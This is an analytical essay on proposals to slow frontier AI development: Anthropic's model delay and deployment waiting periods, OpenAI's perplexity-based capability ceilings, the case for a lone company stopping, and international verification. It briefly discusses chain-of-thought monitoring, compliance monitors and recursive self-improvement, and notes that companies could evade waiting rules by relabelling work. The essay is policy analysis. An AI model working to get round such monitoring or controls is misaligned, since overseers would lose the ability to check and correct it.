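Anthropic will probably lose less than that. It can keep improving its existing models, and its rivals have lost time to pauses of their own. Progress may also partly catch up once a temporary slowdown ends, according to a commenter on *AI pause will likely backfire*. If Anthropic keeps installing chips and improving its training methods until January, the new model could finish training less than six weeks late. The commenter worries that powerful AI then arrives somewhat later but the final, most dangerous stretch of development is shorter. Anthropic can reduce this effect by slowing down again near the end of that stretch.

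The six-week delay also looks smaller when compared with the recent acceleration. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast, as METR estimates, what used to take a year takes about 27 weeks. Adding six weeks makes it 33, which is more than a third less time than before. Six weeks is also between 6% and 12% of the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for.

Anthropic had gone public on 19 November, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to ABC News. Share prices move for many reasons, so the rise doesn't show that investors liked the delay, but it weakens the excuse that a public company can't slow down without a shareholder revolt.

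### How a waiting period works

Anthropic's 14-day wait and the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require are both meant to address recursive self-improvement. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which absorbs neutrons to keep a nuclear reactor's chain reaction from running away. Under his proposal, a qualified agency could extend the legal wait for a particular model, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

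A wait doesn't stop research, because staff can keep using the previous model. Suppose Magma works half as fast with the previous model as with the new one. If it could build the next model in 90 days using the new one, a 14-day wait means that it does seven days' worth of work in the first 14 days and the other 83 days' worth at full speed. The next model then takes 97 days. The same sum gives the other entries here:

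| Days to build the next model with no wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 60-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 97 | 120 | 135 |
| 20 | 27 | 40 | 40 |

In the second row, Magma finishes the next model before the longer waits end, so the newest model never contributes to its successor. A 14-day wait lengthens the slow cycle by 8% and the fast one by 35%. The proposal's best feature is that a fixed wait slows development most when development is fastest, without anyone having to predict when that will be.

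Anthropic's own wait will make little difference as long as new generations are months apart. Amodei says the company may lengthen it, and that even a short wait keeps a new model from immediately starting work on its successor.

How well a waiting period works will depend on its definitions. Anthropic's rule covers new models that advance the frontier, so a company with a similar rule could train a series of slightly better models and argue that none of them qualified. Safety work is exempt, and since plenty of research helps both safety and capability, the company could also label capability research as safety work. An outsider would have to read the company's research records to notice either evasion, which is one reason Amodei wants evaluators to have access like an employee's.

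### A ceiling that companies share

Other proposals would limit what models can do rather than how soon a company may use them. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed common limits that developers would promise not to cross until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. One advance he would wait for is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. He also warned that AI could accelerate its own development as soon as 2027, but he didn't say what the first limit should be or when it should take effect, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*.

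He would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and its perplexity is low when it gives high probabilities to the pieces that actually come next. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity. If it uses natural logarithms, a score of 0.99 means that the model typically gives the correct next piece a probability of about 37%, a score of 0.8 means about 45% and a score of 0.7 means about 50%.

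The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 on a test set from OpenAI's own code. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's models became transformative in cybersecurity and mathematics once they scored below 0.8, and that a model at about 0.76 began to solve open mathematical problems. He expects further abilities of that kind to appear between 0.68 and 0.7. A limit at 0.7 might therefore stop companies just before the next large change.

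Pachocki admits that perplexity has several weaknesses as a measure. Companies test on different text, perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any task, and a model that reasons step by step becomes more capable without its perplexity falling. thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that, in OpenAI's own data, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on this measure despite coming almost three years apart, because OpenAI made most of its progress in between through later training and reasoning. A limit on perplexity alone would have missed nearly all of that progress, though Pachocki does want to combine it with other measurements.

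The same article quotes Yudkowsky's objection that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score. If so, a company that stops at 0.7 can't know whether a dangerous ability would have appeared at 0.69 or had already appeared at 0.72. Microsoft's AI chief adds that different companies' scores aren't directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. A neutral evaluator could partly solve this by testing every model on the same unseen text and scoring each model per character. One METR employee, speaking for himself, still thinks perplexity is a much better basis for pacing than computing power, because a large part of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently.

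A shared ceiling would also remove the leader's lead. If Magma reaches the ceiling three months before its rival, the rival catches up while Magma waits, and they start level when the ceiling rises. A leader has the least slack when the race is that close. Raising the ceiling in small steps would shorten each new race, and so would letting a company past only after it has shown that its safeguards are ready.

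Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed something like the second of these on 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Companies would have to show safeguards that match each capability threshold as their models cross it. Altman and Brockman also want to limit how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, and to raise that limit as confidence in safety grows. They argue that people might lose control even of a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding, which is an unusual argument from a company that plans to solve alignment.

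Amodei's essay the same day asked for a similar rule against training or deploying models that reach certain thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. The main difference is who would enforce it. Amodei wants a law, while 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), relaying TechCrunch, says that OpenAI's plan has fewer details, doesn't mention government and doesn't explain how anyone would enforce the requirements. This is a step back from June, when, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*, Altman and Pachocki proposed an international organisation that could slow frontier development when needed.

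Altman and Brockman say that shared standards should keep more cautious companies from losing out. Without enforcement, a standard protects those companies only as long as every competitor follows it.

### Whether to stop alone

If no agreement comes, a careful company has to choose between saving its lead for later and stopping alone. In *Against SURA*, the blogger Scott Alexander defends saving the lead. The timing example above shows the appeal of this position. A company can use each month of its lead only once, so it should want to do so when safety research is most productive, and it will have no lead to use if it has already fallen behind.

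There are also older arguments against a lone halt. In the discussion of *AI pause will likely backfire*, one writer says that a halt by a single company or country isn't credible without assurances, probably wouldn't end the race, and favours the least responsible developers. Amodei makes a similar point about countries, calling a stop or pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

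People who favour a unilateral stop can answer that these arguments assume the rest of the world would not react. *Anthropic’s Pause is the Most Expensive Alarm in Corporate History*, a piece of fiction from April 2026, imagines the reaction if Anthropic stopped. It compares the decision to the cigarette company Philip Morris halting its expansion in the early 1950s because early research had linked heavy smoking to lung cancer. Companies almost never give up their main business over a danger the law still allows them to impose, so people would notice if one did.

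Shutting down a project would give officials stronger evidence of danger than publishing an essay. Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that AI is as dangerous as Magma says. Magma would publish an alarming essay 80% of the time if the danger were real and 40% of the time if it weren't, since essays also attract attention. An essay would then raise the officials' estimate only to 18%. Magma would shut down its most valuable project 20% of the time if the danger were real and 1% of the time if it weren't, so a shutdown would raise their estimate to 69%. The numbers are invented, but they show why years of warnings from people who continue to build the technology might have achieved so little.

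The AI 2040 roadmap treats one company stopping alone as a serious option, which it calls "self-immolation". The company would let rivals overtake it, put everything it has into safety research and give the results to whoever eventually hands off to AI. The roadmap doubts that any chief executive would allow this, but finds it quite plausible that people would in hindsight see it as the obviously moral choice. It acknowledges that rivals might fail to use the research properly, but warns that companies have a selfish reason to believe this.

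The fictional story makes the world's reaction look too easy. A reader objected that the company in it publishes no evidence, yet five influential countries immediately sign a joint statement. The writer defended the story in a comment, accepting much of the criticism of how the pause unfolds but saying the story was meant to question the claim that worse companies would simply move ahead. A real company that stopped could strengthen its case by publishing the tests that had alarmed it.

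Whether a company should stop alone depends on how much more careful it is than the rivals that would replace it, and how likely it is to change their behaviour. Suppose the total risk is 20% if Magma continues, 25% if it stops and nobody follows, and 8% if its stop leads to an agreement. Magma should then stop if the chance of an agreement is above 29%. If Magma is no safer than its rivals, stopping doesn't raise the risk even if nobody follows, so any chance of an agreement is enough to justify it. Companies tend to overrate their own caution, so they will tend to require too high a chance of an agreement before stopping.

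Most AI companies argue only about a pause that others ignore, which avoids the question of whether a universal pause would be desirable. According to thezvi, Scott Alexander asked Amodei whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if all relevant parties joined. The answer would separate Amodei's reasons, because a pause that included China would address his worry about authoritarian states, but not his objections that AI has great benefits and that Anthropic can build it safely. thezvi presumes that Amodei would oppose even a universal pause, and wants him to say so.

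### Who could make everyone slow down

*Pacing the Frontier*, a statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies in July 2026, says that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow the whole frontier deliberately. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They include Amodei, Pachocki, OpenAI's Mark Chen and Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao.

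The letter's signatories asked for the ability to slow down rather than an actual slowdown. That made the letter easier to sign, even for people who think the ability will never be needed, but it left the hardest part to others. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally" and that the world must coordinate to survive. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms themselves before the government got involved.

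Some critics think pacing is infeasible because somebody will always decline to take part. Freedom Bunker quotes reactions to Amodei's second essay that point to Google, which had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasts Meta with OpenAI, which slowed its training in August. These examples are good evidence against relying on voluntary pacing, but weaker evidence against a law, which Google and Meta would have to obey.

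Others suspect the companies' motives. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, wrote that regulating laboratories that have many lawyers would let them write the rules and shut out new competitors. He also objected that Amodei devotes pages to aligning AI and none to aligning the officials who would control it. The second objection is serious because an agency that can extend a waiting period can favour one company over another. Published criteria and a right of appeal would help.

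The charge of self-interest fits some proposals better than others. Expensive audits favour large companies over small ones. But a waiting period on models that advance the frontier holds back the leader most, because a follower can catch up without triggering it. A shared ceiling also affects the leader most. If Anthropic and OpenAI are as far ahead as they believe, they are proposing to give up part of what makes them valuable, though a company that expected to lose its lead anyway might be glad to have everyone else slowed.

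The US government has so far preferred voluntary measures. In September, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which emphasises self-regulation. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. He has opposed broad restrictions on AI development. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterms, so The Straits Times expects more scrutiny of AI companies and a possible clash with the president. Some lawmakers are discussing a Senate committee to coordinate AI policy. Congress is now much more likely to debate a speed limit than to enact one, because a law would probably need either Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

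Even willing companies may not be able to agree on a pace without government support, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult, as Amodei acknowledges. Congress or regulators could take a narrower step than setting a speed limit by clarifying which safety agreements between competitors are lawful.

Agreement with China is harder still. The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. A hotline could help either government respond to an accident, but it wouldn't commit either to slow down. Rendall and colleagues judge that China doesn't appear determined to race to superintelligence, which suggests there is room for a deal. But Beijing could reasonably suspect that a proposed limit was meant to preserve an American lead. Amodei wants such a lead, and supports restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment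 to China to keep it.

thezvi thinks the United States has a larger lead than Amodei suggests and other ways to restrain China, so he doesn't accept China as a strong reason to keep going at full speed. If he is right, American companies could slow down together for some months before they needed China's agreement. They could use those months to develop ways of verifying a deal. The AI 2040 roadmap suggests several that AI systems could help to build, including chips that report how people use them, searches for secret projects, and monitors that tell the other side only whether a developer is complying.
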